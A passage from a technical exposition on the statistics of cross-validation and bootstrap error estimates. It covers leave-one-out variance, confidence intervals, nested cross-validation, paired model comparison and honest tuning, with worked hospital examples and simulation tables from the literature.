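Efron's alternative in 1983 was to draw n examples from the sample with replacement, train a rule on them, and test it on the examples that the draw missed. A draw misses any given example with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.368, so each rule trains on about 63.2% of the distinct examples. Averaging over many draws gives an estimate that is usually pessimistic. Efron's .632 estimate reduces this bias by combining it with the optimistic training error:

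0.368 × training error + 0.632 × bootstrap test error

The bootstrap can reduce noise because many different rules predict each example. For instance, on a sample with 50 labels of each kind, leave-one-out estimates the risk of the majority rule as 1. The majority varies among the bootstrap samples that miss a given example, and the rule is wrong about 54% of the time. The .632 estimate is therefore about 0.53, close to the true risk of 0.5.

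The fixed weights can also cause a large bias. If the labels are coin flips and the inputs are all distinct, a nearest-neighbour rule has a training error of 0 and a bootstrap test error of about 0.5. The .632 estimate is then about 0.32, although the true risk is 0.5. Efron and Tibshirani introduced the .632+ estimate in 1997 to deal with such overfitting by giving the training error less weight. They reported that it substantially outperformed cross-validation in 24 simulation experiments.

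### Older experiments

In a 1995 study, Kohavi ran a decision-tree learner and a naive Bayes classifier more than half a million times on real data sets. He recommended ten folds with the class balance preserved, even when there was enough computing power for more. This advice was for choosing between models, and the study measured how much the estimates varied, not how far they were from the true risk of each trained rule.

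Braga-Neto and Dougherty (2004) measured how far error estimates fell from the true error for linear discriminants, nearest neighbours and decision trees, using small samples of simulated and breast-cancer data. Cross-validation was much less biased than the training error but too variable for individual estimates to be reliable. Bootstrap estimates varied less but took more computation and were often more biased. These results support caution about cross-validation in small samples, whatever the number of folds.

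Zhang and Yang argued in 2015 that the claim that leave-one-out has high variance is not true in general. O'Connell and Speiser's identity now specifies precisely when the claim is wrong, and the majority rule is an example where it holds.

### Choosing the number of folds

For least squares and ridge regression with a fixed penalty, leave-one-out is the natural choice because the shortcut formula needs only one fit and the bias is as small as cross-validation allows. The case for it is strongest when the sample is barely large enough for the model, as with 50 examples and 45 features.

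When there is no shortcut for computing the leave-one-out estimate, ten folds are a sensible default for a model that changes smoothly with its data. In the mean-label example at n = 100, ten folds give a typical error of 0.145 instead of 0.144, with a tenth of the fits. They also protect against the worst behaviour of leave-one-out. For the majority rule on 100 coin flips, ten folds roughly halve the typical error, and five folds reduce it a little further.

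With only a few dozen examples, fitting the rule n times is usually feasible, so computing both the leave-one-out estimate and one with fewer folds is worthwhile. A large difference between them suggests either a steep learning curve or a sample near a tie. Both estimates can be imprecise even when they agree closely. For a fixed rule that errs 30% of the time, an estimate from 20 examples has a standard error of about 0.10, regardless of the number of folds.

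With tens of thousands of examples and a slow model, five folds are often enough, provided the learning curve has flattened by four fifths of the sample. If there is enough compute for more fits, adding folds reduces both bias and partition noise, while repeating cross-validation with new random splits reduces only the noise. Repetition is more useful when the fold size has to stay fixed, for example to preserve the class balance.

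## Putting an error bar on the estimate

The simplest error bar comes from treating the n deleted losses as independent measurements. If s is their standard deviation, the standard error of D(S) is s/√n and the 95% interval is D(S) ± 1.96 s/√n.

Suppose a hospital's rule makes 36 errors in 200 deleted tests. Then D(S) = 0.18 and s² is about 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148. The standard error is √(0.148/200) = 0.027, so the interval is 0.18 ± 0.053, or 0.127 to 0.233. Computing this interval requires no further training, and it is far narrower than the worst-case margins from stability bounds.

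With very few errors, the formula can give an interval that includes negative risks. Two errors in 200, for example, give 0.010 ± 0.014. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) avoid this in *Cross-validation* by building the interval for arcsin √risk, whose standard error is about 1/(2√n) whatever the risk, and then converting back. Two errors then give 0.001 to 0.028, and 36 errors give 0.130 to 0.236, which is close to the simple interval.

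### What the simple standard error leaves out

The deleted losses are not independent. Let v be the variance of one deleted loss and c the covariance between two of them. For a symmetric algorithm,

Var(D) = v/n + (1 − 1/n)c

The squared standard error, s²/n, averages (v − c)/n, which is exactly c less than the true variance. For the majority rule on 100 coin flips, it averages 0.0023, while the true variance is 0.0224, a difference of c = 0.0201.

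The 95% interval for this rule contains the true risk of 0.5 on only 86% of samples. On the 8% of samples with a tie, every deleted loss is 1, so s = 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 1. Ties become rarer as n grows, and the coverage slowly approaches 95%. The parity rule's coverage stays at 0 because its deleted losses are all equal on every sample, so its interval has zero width and misses the true risk by 0.5.

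The error bar can also stay too narrow in large samples for a more ordinary rule, such as the nearest-neighbour rule. If labels are coin flips and inputs are drawn uniformly from a line segment, two deleted losses are equal when the examples are each other's nearest neighbour, and independent otherwise. In large samples about two thirds of examples belong to such a pair, so the variance of D(S) is about 0.417/n, while the simple formula gives 0.25/n. As a result, the nominal 95% interval covers the true risk about 87% of the time, however large n is.

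### Why nobody can simply estimate the missing covariance

The analyst cannot correct for this by estimating c from the losses and adding it. If μ is the mean loss, the squared losses average v + μ² and the products of two different losses average c + μ², so separating c from μ² would require knowing μ, the quantity the analyst set out to estimate.

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution. For leave-one-out, the parity rule gives a quick proof, which starts by assuming that some formula turns the n deleted losses into an unbiased estimate of Var(D).

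1. A rule that is always right has only zero losses, and its estimate has no variance. The formula must therefore return 0 when all the losses are 0.
2. A rule that is always wrong has losses of 1 and again no variance, so the formula must return 0 when all the losses are 1.
3. The parity rule on coin flips produces one of these two patterns on every sample, each half the time. The formula would always return 0, but the variance of D(S) is 0.25.

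The theorem rules out a formula that works in every case, but it still allows a consistent estimator, one whose relative error vanishes as n grows, for algorithms whose stability makes c negligible.

To see how, let gᵢ be the deleted loss on zᵢ minus the true risk of the rule that produced it. With the other examples held fixed, gᵢ averages zero over zᵢ. Let g₁′ be the same quantity as g₁ for the rule trained without z₁ and z₂, and define g₂′ similarly. Since g₁′ does not involve z₂, its product with g₂ averages zero. The products g₁g₂′ and g₁′g₂′ average zero for the same reason, which leaves

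E[g₁g₂] = E[(g₁ − g₁′)(g₂ − g₂′)]

Each factor on the right is a change caused by one deletion. If these changes are of order 1/n, their product is of order 1/n², which is negligible compared with the sampling variance of order 1/n. Lei uses the same technique with replacements instead of deletions.

### The central limit theorem

In 2020, Bayle, Bayle and colleagues, in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, turned this idea into a central limit theorem that covers leave-one-out. Recall that R̄(S) is the average true risk of the n deleted rules. Under their conditions, the distribution of

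√n (D(S) − R̄(S))/σ

approaches a standard normal. Here σ² is the variance, over examples z, of the expected loss on z, averaged over training sets.

The main condition concerns loss stability, γ, which is the mean square of the change in a rule's loss on a fresh example minus its true risk when one training example is replaced. The theorem requires nγ/σ² to approach zero. The gap D(S) − R̄(S) is then nearly an average of n independent terms, one for each example. For leave-one-out, the part of √n(D(S) − R̄(S)) not captured by these terms has a variance of at most 1.5(n − 1)γ. The theorem also requires a mild restriction on very large losses.

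If an algorithm has uniform stability of order 1/n, as ridge regression does with bounded data and a suitable penalty, then γ is of order 1/n² and the condition holds for any fixed σ² above zero. The condition is much harder to meet with the 0-1 loss, because a change in that loss has size 0 or 1, so its mean square is the probability of a change. Bayle and colleagues list nearest-neighbour rules among the algorithms their assumptions cover. But with noisy labels and a fixed number of neighbours, the probability of a change is of order 1/n, so nγ does not vanish, and the coin-flip example shows that the interval can fail.

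For the variance, they use

(1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − D(S))²

where ℓᵢ is the deleted loss on zᵢ. With the 0-1 loss this is D(S)(1 − D(S)). The resulting interval is the simple one, apart from a factor of (n − 1)/n in the variance. Bayle and colleagues prove that the estimator is consistent for leave-one-out if, in addition, the mean squared change in the loss itself is small compared with σ². They believe it is the first estimator with such a guarantee. Their other estimator uses the spread of losses within each fold, which does not exist when a fold contains one example.

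The experiments tested the intervals on data about particle collisions and flight delays, using random forests, neural networks and penalised linear models, with 500 training sets at each size from 700 to 11,000. Ten-fold 95% intervals had coverage near 95% even at n = 700, and in the examples shown they were also the narrowest of those compared. For ridge regression, the leave-one-out intervals were almost identical to the ten-fold ones, while an interval from a general concentration bound was at least 91 times wider.

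These experiments mostly used strong penalties and shallow trees. With a weaker penalty for the neural network and deeper trees for the forest, intervals for a single algorithm still worked well, because σ² was large too. Whether the intervals work depends on the size of the instability relative to the ordinary noise in the losses.

### The risk at the centre of the interval

The theorem of Bayle and colleagues gives an interval for R̄(S), the average risk of the rules trained with one point left out. The interval also works for R(S), the risk of the rule trained on the full sample, if the two risks differ by much less than 1/√n. Hypothesis stability of order 1/n is enough to guarantee this condition.

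Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, instead centre the estimate on the average risk at the training size, which is Rₙ₋₁ for leave-one-out. This target does not move with the sample, so the variation in the trained rules now counts as error. The limiting variance of √n(D(S) − Rₙ₋₁) is

σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρ

The first term comes from the examples' use as test points, and the second from their effect on the risk of the rules they train. The third term, ρ, is the covariance between these two effects of an example. The theorem requires conditions on replacing one example and on replacing two, so that the effect of replacing one hardly depends on the other.

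Lei shows that the two targets lead to the same interval if replacing one example changes the true risk by much less than σ/n, in root mean square. This condition is less demanding than it looks, because the risk is often far more stable than the loss. For example, when the algorithm estimates the mean of Gaussian labels under squared loss, a replacement changes the loss on a fresh example by order 1/n but the true risk only by order n^(−3/2). The estimated mean is close to the value that minimizes the risk, so small changes in it have little effect on the risk.

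When the condition fails, the simple interval can have the wrong width for the average risk, because its width accounts only for σ₁². It is too narrow if σ₂² + 2ρ is positive and too wide if it is negative. Lei expects ρ to be positive because a good example is both easy to predict and useful for training. The interval would then be too narrow.

When the two targets differ, the variance around the average risk is hard to estimate, and Lei sees no clear way to do it consistently without extra examples. If some are held in reserve, one can swap each in turn for an example in the sample, recompute the whole estimate, multiply the change by n and square it, then take half the average of these squares. As few as √n reserved examples can be enough. But with 400 examples, 20 of them in reserve, leave-one-out without a shortcut needs over 7,500 extra fits.

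### Linear regression and the rule in hand

Bates and colleagues show that, for ordinary least squares with a correct linear model and Gaussian noise, the estimate hardly follows R(S). It has little tendency to be higher on samples that happen to produce a worse rule.

The argument uses the classical fact that the residuals are independent of the fitted coefficients once the inputs are fixed. Each deleted residual is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, so D(S) depends only on the residuals and the inputs. The true risk of the trained rule, R(S), depends only on its coefficients. D(S) and R(S) are therefore independent given the inputs.

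Suppose two hospitals drew patients with identical measurements from the same population but with independent noise in the outcomes. The deleted estimate from one hospital would be exactly as informative about the risk of the other hospital's rule as about the risk of its own.

When the number of features p grows in proportion to n, the correlation between D(S) and R(S) tends to zero. The inputs could make the two move together, but they contribute only order 1/n² to the variance of R(S), while the noise in the labels contributes order 1/n. In a simulation with 100 examples and 20 features, Bates and colleagues found that the ten-fold cross-validation estimate had a correlation below 1% with R(S) and 8.5% with the average risk of the ten rules trained during cross-validation.

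The practical effect is modest in this case. With noise variance σ², the deleted estimate has a typical error of roughly 0.20σ² around the average risk and 0.22σ² around R(S). The difference disappears as n grows with p fixed, because R(S) varies only by order 1/n. An estimate can be accurate for R(S) without tracking its small variations.

The theorem is also specific to unpenalised least squares. In their simulations, the correlation rose as high as 15% for ridge regression with strong penalties, and for logistic regression it was small but higher than for least squares. The deleted estimate for the artificial algorithm of Nachum and colleagues follows R(S) perfectly.

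### Coverage in small samples

Bates and colleagues also measured how often the simple interval misses, using ten folds and nominal 90% intervals, which should miss 10% of the time. The table compares its miss rates for R(S) with those of nested cross-validation, the alternative they propose.

| Setting | Simple interval misses | Nested interval misses | Width of nested relative to simple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
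| Logistic regression, n = 100, 20 features, best possible error 33% | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Sparse logistic regression, n = 90, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Sparse logistic regression, n = 200, 1,000 features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Lasso, n = 100, 500 features | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates in 50 US communities, 99 features | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |

The two sparse logistic rows have independent features. In the first, the simple formula underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65. The interval missed the average risk 30% of the time, about as often as it missed R(S), so changing the target would not have fixed its coverage. For least squares with 20 features, coverage was poor until n reached about 400. The number of folds made little difference, though more folds helped somewhat in small samples.

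Nested cross-validation measures the error of the estimate directly, by repeating the whole exercise inside the sample:

1. Hold out one fold, and compute the cross-validation estimate from the remaining examples alone.
2. Train a rule on those remaining examples and find its average loss on the held-out fold.
3. Square the difference between the two numbers, then subtract the estimated sampling variance of the held-out average.
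4. Average the results over all folds and many random partitions.

The subtraction is justified because the held-out average is unbiased for the true risk of the rule it tests. Its error is therefore uncorrelated with the error of the inner estimate, and the mean squared difference between the two is the MSE of the inner estimate plus the sampling variance of the held-out average. Subtracting therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the MSE around R(S), but for the smaller sample and one fold fewer. Bates and colleagues multiply this estimate by (K − 1)/K to adjust for the sample size. They also correct the centre of the interval for bias.

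The identity holds for any inner estimate, including the deleted estimate. Suppose a hospital holds out 20 of 200 patients and finds D = 0.17 on the other 180, and the rule trained on those 180 makes six errors on the 20 held out. Subtracting the estimated sampling variance, 0.0111, from the squared difference, 0.13² = 0.0169, leaves 0.0058. With five errors, the result would be negative. The result from a single split is mostly noise, so Bates and colleagues averaged over 200 random partitions. This took about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation, but only about ten seconds for their first logistic example.

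These failures do not contradict the central limit theorem. Bayle and colleagues' interval is nearly identical to the simple one, and Bates and colleagues accept that its coverage is correct when p is fixed and n grows. Bates and colleagues suggest that the limit is a poor approximation at their sample sizes, or that the difference in target matters. Bayle and colleagues tested stable algorithms on at least 700 examples, while most of the failures above involve 100 or fewer examples and often more features than examples. For such data, the nested interval is the safer choice, although it missed 14% of the time on the crime data.

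### A check on one's own data

Someone who has run leave-one-out without a shortcut already has the n deleted rules and can measure how much they differ. For a two-class classifier, this takes a few hundred inputs from outside the sample, which don't need labels. Let q be the number of deleted rules that disagree with the full rule on an input, averaged over these inputs.

The covariance argument above gives q a scale. Since a change in the 0-1 loss is at most 1, the variance of D(S) − R̄(S) is at most roughly (s² + q)/n. Take the hospital with 36 errors in 200 tests and 500 further patients whose outcomes are unknown:

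| Total changes over the 500 patients | q | Upper limit for the 95% half-width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the simple interval of ±0.053 is reasonable. In the third, the hospital should not trust the simple interval and should use the nested method or a fresh test set instead. The same count limits the gap between R̄(S) and R(S) to about q/n, which is 0.01 even in the last row.

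The inputs must come from outside the sample. Deleting one sample point never changes a nearest-neighbour rule's prediction at another, because the other point is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule would appear perfectly stable if tested on the sample. When predictions are numerical, counting the changed predictions is useless, because almost every deletion changes almost every prediction slightly. The analyst then needs labelled examples from outside the sample, and q becomes the sum over deletions of the squared change in loss, averaged over those examples.

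The interval can still be right when the count is high. Nachum and colleagues describe an artificial algorithm that changes its predictions on half of all inputs after any deletion, yet its deleted estimate has no error.

A low count does not guarantee that q is small or that coverage is correct. If no prediction changes at 500 inputs, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of inputs are sensitive to any deletion. But the prediction at a sensitive input might change under all 200 deletions, so q could still be as high as 1.2. The count also describes only one sample, whereas coverage depends on how the procedure behaves over all samples. For example, the majority rule gives a count of zero on the 92% of 100-flip samples without a tie and a count of 50 on the rest.

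The check also cannot detect dependence between examples. In the earlier file that lists every patient twice, deleting one copy leaves a nearest-neighbour rule unchanged everywhere, so the count is zero and the simple interval has zero width.

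## Using the estimate to choose between models

The error bar on one deleted estimate is often wider than the gap between two competing models. But the difference between two estimates can be more precise than either estimate, because both models are tested on the same examples. Examples that are hard to predict raise both error counts, so their effect cancels in the difference.

Take the hospital whose rule made 36 errors in 200 deleted tests, and call that rule's algorithm model A. Model B makes 30 errors, 24 of them on patients whom A also gets wrong. So A alone errs on 12 patients and B alone on 6. The estimated difference in risk is 6/200 = 0.03. The difference in loss is 1 or −1 for 18 patients and 0 for the rest, which gives a standard error of

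√((18/200 − 0.03²)/200) = 0.021

Treating the two estimates as independent would give 0.037. The sampling term now depends on how often the models disagree, not on how often they err. With 36 and 30 errors in every row:

| Shared errors | Patients on whom only one model errs | Standard error of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 6 | 0.012 |
| 24 | 18 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 56 | 0.037 |
| 0 | 66 | 0.041 |

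Five shared errors is about what we would expect if the models erred independently, so pairing does not make the comparison more precise there. In the last row, the models fail on different patients, so ignoring the pairing would understate the uncertainty.

Even the paired 95% interval, 0.03 ± 0.041, includes zero. If each of the 18 disagreements were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur 24% of the time. At the same rates, the hospital would need about 380 patients for the interval to exclude zero, or about 1,170 without pairing.

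The central limit theorem that Bayle and colleagues proved in 2020 also covers paired differences. Their one-sided test declares B better at the 5% level if the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The difference here is 1.42 standard errors, so the test does not declare B better. In their ten-fold experiments with stable algorithms, this test detected real improvements more often than a holdout test and several popular t-tests, while keeping false alarms to at most 5%. With the less stable versions of the neural network and forest, every test except the holdout test exceeded 5%. Pairing had removed much of the ordinary noise in the losses, so the instability was no longer small compared with the noise that remained.

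### Models that are too similar

This can happen even when both models are very stable. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) compares two lasso fits whose penalties differ slightly. The central limit theorem's condition is that the ratio nγ/σ² (loss stability relative to noise) approaches zero. A single lasso fit meets this condition, but for the difference between the two fits, the ratio grows at least as fast as √n.

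A rough count of orders explains the growth, for a penalty of the size that cross-validation tends to choose:

1. The slightly larger penalty shrinks each nonzero coefficient by an extra amount of order 1/n, so σ² for the difference in loss is of order 1/n².
2. If a feature has no real effect, its estimated coefficient varies by order 1/√n between samples, and the lasso sets it to zero when it falls below a threshold of about the same size.
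3. Replacing one example moves the estimate by order 1/n, so it crosses the threshold with probability of order 1/√n.
4. A crossing changes the difference between the fits by order 1/n. Hence γ is of order 1/√n × 1/n², and nγ/σ² is of order √n.

In simulations with ten features, six of them irrelevant, confidence intervals for the difference in risk between two similar lasso fits contained the true difference far less often than they should have, even with 100,000 examples. Comparisons between ridge regression fits, which involve no threshold, stayed stable. The true differences between the lasso fits are tiny, so the main danger is falsely claiming an improvement rather than choosing a bad prediction rule.

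A safe alternative is to compute a 97.5% interval for each model separately and subtract the opposite ends. If each interval is valid, the result covers the difference at least 95% of the time in large samples. For the hospital it gives 0.03 ± 0.117, almost three times as wide as the paired interval, because it does not account for the cancellation in the paired difference.

### A constant chance of choosing the larger model

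Leave-one-out can also keep choosing the wrong model no matter how much data there is. *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (Lei, 2017) gives an example in which the labels are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. One model always predicts 0. The larger model is the earlier mean-label algorithm, which predicts ȳ, so its risk under squared loss is higher by ȳ².

For leave-one-out we can work out the choice exactly. Let s² be the sample variance of the labels, with divisor n − 1. The two deleted estimates are

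- s²(1 − 1/n) + ȳ² for the model that predicts 0
- s²(1 + 1/(n − 1)) for the model that predicts the mean

The larger model has the lower estimate when t² = nȳ²/s² exceeds 1 + n/(n − 1), which is about 2. The chance of choosing the larger model is about 17% at n = 20 and never falls below 15.7%, the probability that a squared standard normal variable exceeds 2.

The estimated difference is about 2/n − ȳ², while the true difference is ȳ². Leave-one-out therefore chooses the larger model on exactly the samples where that model's predictions are worst. The excess risk on those samples is small, averaging 3.6/n, or 0.0036 at n = 1,000, against a risk of 1, so the mistake matters mainly to someone who wants to know whether an effect exists.

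The same argument applies to nested linear models that both contain the truth. Suppose m examples train the models and r examples test them.

1. The larger model's excess risk comes only from estimating coefficients that should be zero. It is of order 1/m.
2. The two models' predictions differ by order 1/√m. On each test example, the noise in the label multiplies this difference, so the average over r tests fluctuates by order 1/√(mr).
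3. The true difference divided by the noise is therefore of order √(r/m). Leave-one-out has n tests and trains on n − 1 examples, so this ratio stays near 1.

Shao proved the general result in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (1993). The remedy, described in the abstract as "somewhat shocking", is to let the fraction of examples held out for testing approach one as the sample grows, whereas in leave-one-out it approaches zero. Zhang showed in *Model Selection Via Multifold Cross Validation* (1993) that leaving out many examples is asymptotically equivalent to the final prediction error criterion, which adds a penalty for each coefficient to the training error.

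In the Gaussian example, an analyst who trains on m examples and averages over all possible splits chooses the larger model when t² exceeds 1 + n/m. The next table also includes the case of a true mean of 0.2, where the larger model is usually better.

| Share used for training | Threshold for t² | Larger model chosen, true mean 0, large n | Larger model chosen, true mean 0.2, n = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
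| All but one example | 2 | 16% | 72% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 15% | 71% |
| 50% | 3 | 8% | 61% |
| 10% | 11 | 0.1% | 9% |

Training on 10% of the data almost eliminates the false choices, but at n = 100 it misses most real effects of this size. Missing a real effect is the worse mistake for prediction, since always predicting 0 has a risk of 1.04 and the sample mean has a risk of about 1.01. Lei adds that the best tuning parameter often depends on the sample size, so a value chosen on a small training portion may not suit the full sample. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) calls leave-one-out the least trustworthy option for comparing procedures, but warns that the right split depends on the goal.

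An ordinary significance test is another option. In *On Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Rivals and Personnaz (1999) preferred such tests to leave-one-out for both linear and nonlinear models. A test at the 5% level also makes false choices at a constant rate, but the analyst sets that rate.

None of this applies when the smaller model omits a real effect, because the difference in risk stays fixed as n grows and the noise becomes negligible. Flexible methods that converge more slowly than a correct linear model are also easier to tell apart. Yang (2007), in *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures*, proves that the test portion need not dominate the training portion if at least one of the two methods converges this slowly and one is clearly better. *Cross Validation for Comparing Multiple Density Estimation Procedures* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion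 for density estimates.

The condition, as Lei states it in the 2025 review, is that the number of tests times the excess risk of the worse method must grow without limit. If that excess risk is of order n^(−0.8), the true difference exceeds the noise by a factor of order n^0.1. Ignoring constants, the factor is only about 2 at n = 1,000 and about 4 at n = 1,000,000. The theorem covers a fixed number of folds, not leave-one-out.

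### Model confidence sets

When the data don't show which of two models is better, choosing one is partly arbitrary. Yang warns that a forced choice can substantially reduce accuracy and suggests averaging the models' predictions instead. Another option is to report a model confidence set, which keeps every candidate that the data have not shown to be worse than another.

Lei's method from 2017, cross-validation with confidence, builds such a set from the losses that cross-validation has already produced. For each candidate model:

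1. Subtract each competitor's loss from the candidate's loss, example by example.
2. Divide each average difference by its standard error, and record the largest of these ratios. A large value means that some competitor looks clearly better.
3. Centre the differences at zero, multiply them by random Gaussian numbers, and find the largest ratio again. Using the same random number for every competitor preserves the correlations between them.
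4. Repeat step 3 a few hundred times. Keep the candidate if more than 5% of the simulated values exceed the recorded one.

The set always contains the ordinary cross-validation winner, apart from simulation error. With 50 models and a few hundred examples, the extra computation took under five seconds. Leave-one-out needs the 2025 version, which uses the spread of all the differences together instead of the spread within each fold. For the hospital, model A is 1.42 standard errors worse than B, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.08, so both models stay in the set.

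An analyst can then choose from the set on other grounds, such as simplicity. Lei proves that the smallest model in the set is the true linear model with probability approaching 1, if the 5% level shrinks slowly as n grows. The training portion does not have to shrink. In the Gaussian example with large n, |t| must exceed about 3.8 before the procedure drops the model that predicts 0. When the true mean is 0, the procedure wrongly drops it in about 1 in 7,000 samples, compared with 16% for plain leave-one-out.

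That caution can hurt model selection in small samples. In Lei's simulations, with 16 candidate linear models and five folds, the smallest model in the set was often too small at n = 40, and other methods did better. From n = 320 on, it was correct every time, while ordinary cross-validation did not improve as n grew.

The guarantee that the set contains the best model is harder to prove than this consistency result. In 2017 Lei could justify it for several folds only by ignoring the dependence between them. Kissel and Lei proved it without ignoring this dependence in *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with High-Dimensional Gaussian Comparison* (2022), but their stability condition excludes pairs of models that both estimate the truth with errors of order 1/√n, such as nested linear models that contain the truth. An older form of the set, which compares separate intervals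 for each model, avoids the unstable differences between models but usually keeps more of them.

### The winner's estimate is too low

The smallest of many noisy estimates tends to belong to a model that was lucky on this sample. Suppose M models all have a true risk of 0.18, and n = 200. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.027. With normal errors, the smallest estimate has these averages:

| M | Errors of different models independent | Each pair disagrees on 9% of examples |
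| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.165 | 0.172 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.157 |
| 100 | 0.112 | 0.142 |

Shared errors reduce the bias, because an error common to all the models doesn't affect which one is chosen. But even in the right-hand column, searching over 100 settings makes the reported risk too low by almost 0.04.

To avoid this bias, each deletion has to repeat the whole search. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Honest leave-one-out cross-validation for estimating post-tuning generalization error*, do this with two nested loops:

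1. Remove example i.
2. Run leave-one-out on the other n − 1 examples for every setting, and choose the setting with the lowest estimate.
3. Train with that setting on the n − 1 examples, and test the rule on example i.
4. Repeat for every i and average the losses.

Repeating the leave-one-out tuning after each example is deleted gives the deleted estimate of the whole procedure, including tuning, so its mean is exactly the average risk of the tuned rule at size n − 1. Without a shortcut, 100 examples and 20 settings require about 99,000 inner fits, even if each pair of removed examples is fitted only once per setting because the order of removal doesn't matter.

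Wang and Zou tested the method on support vector machines, using 500 simulated samples at each size. The "plug-in" estimate is the lowest leave-one-out error found during tuning. The last two columns give the root-mean-square error around the average true error.

| n | True error | Honest estimate | Plug-in estimate | Typical error, honest | Typical error, plug-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
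| 100 | 27.06% | 27.11% | 24.37% | 6.13 points | 5.95 points |
| 200 | 24.40% | 24.39% | 22.69% | 3.70 points | 3.55 points |
| 300 | 23.47% | 23.36% | 22.19% | 3.00 points | 2.92 points |

The honest estimate removes nearly all the bias, but its typical error is slightly larger because it varies more between samples. Efron and Tibshirani's .632+ estimate did a little better at n = 100, where its typical error was 5.91 points, but much worse at n = 300, where it was 4.24 points. But on real forest-cover data, the .632+ estimate had the smallest typical error of the three at every sample size.

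For one tuned model, the honest estimate is not clearly worth the extra fits if only the typical error matters. The estimate is more useful when an analyst compares algorithms tuned to different extents. In the right-hand column of the table for M equally good models, an algorithm with 100 settings appears better by 0.03 than an equally good one with two settings, which is as large as the hospital's difference between A and B. Running the honest procedure for both algorithms removes this advantage, and the analyst can still pair the resulting losses example by example.
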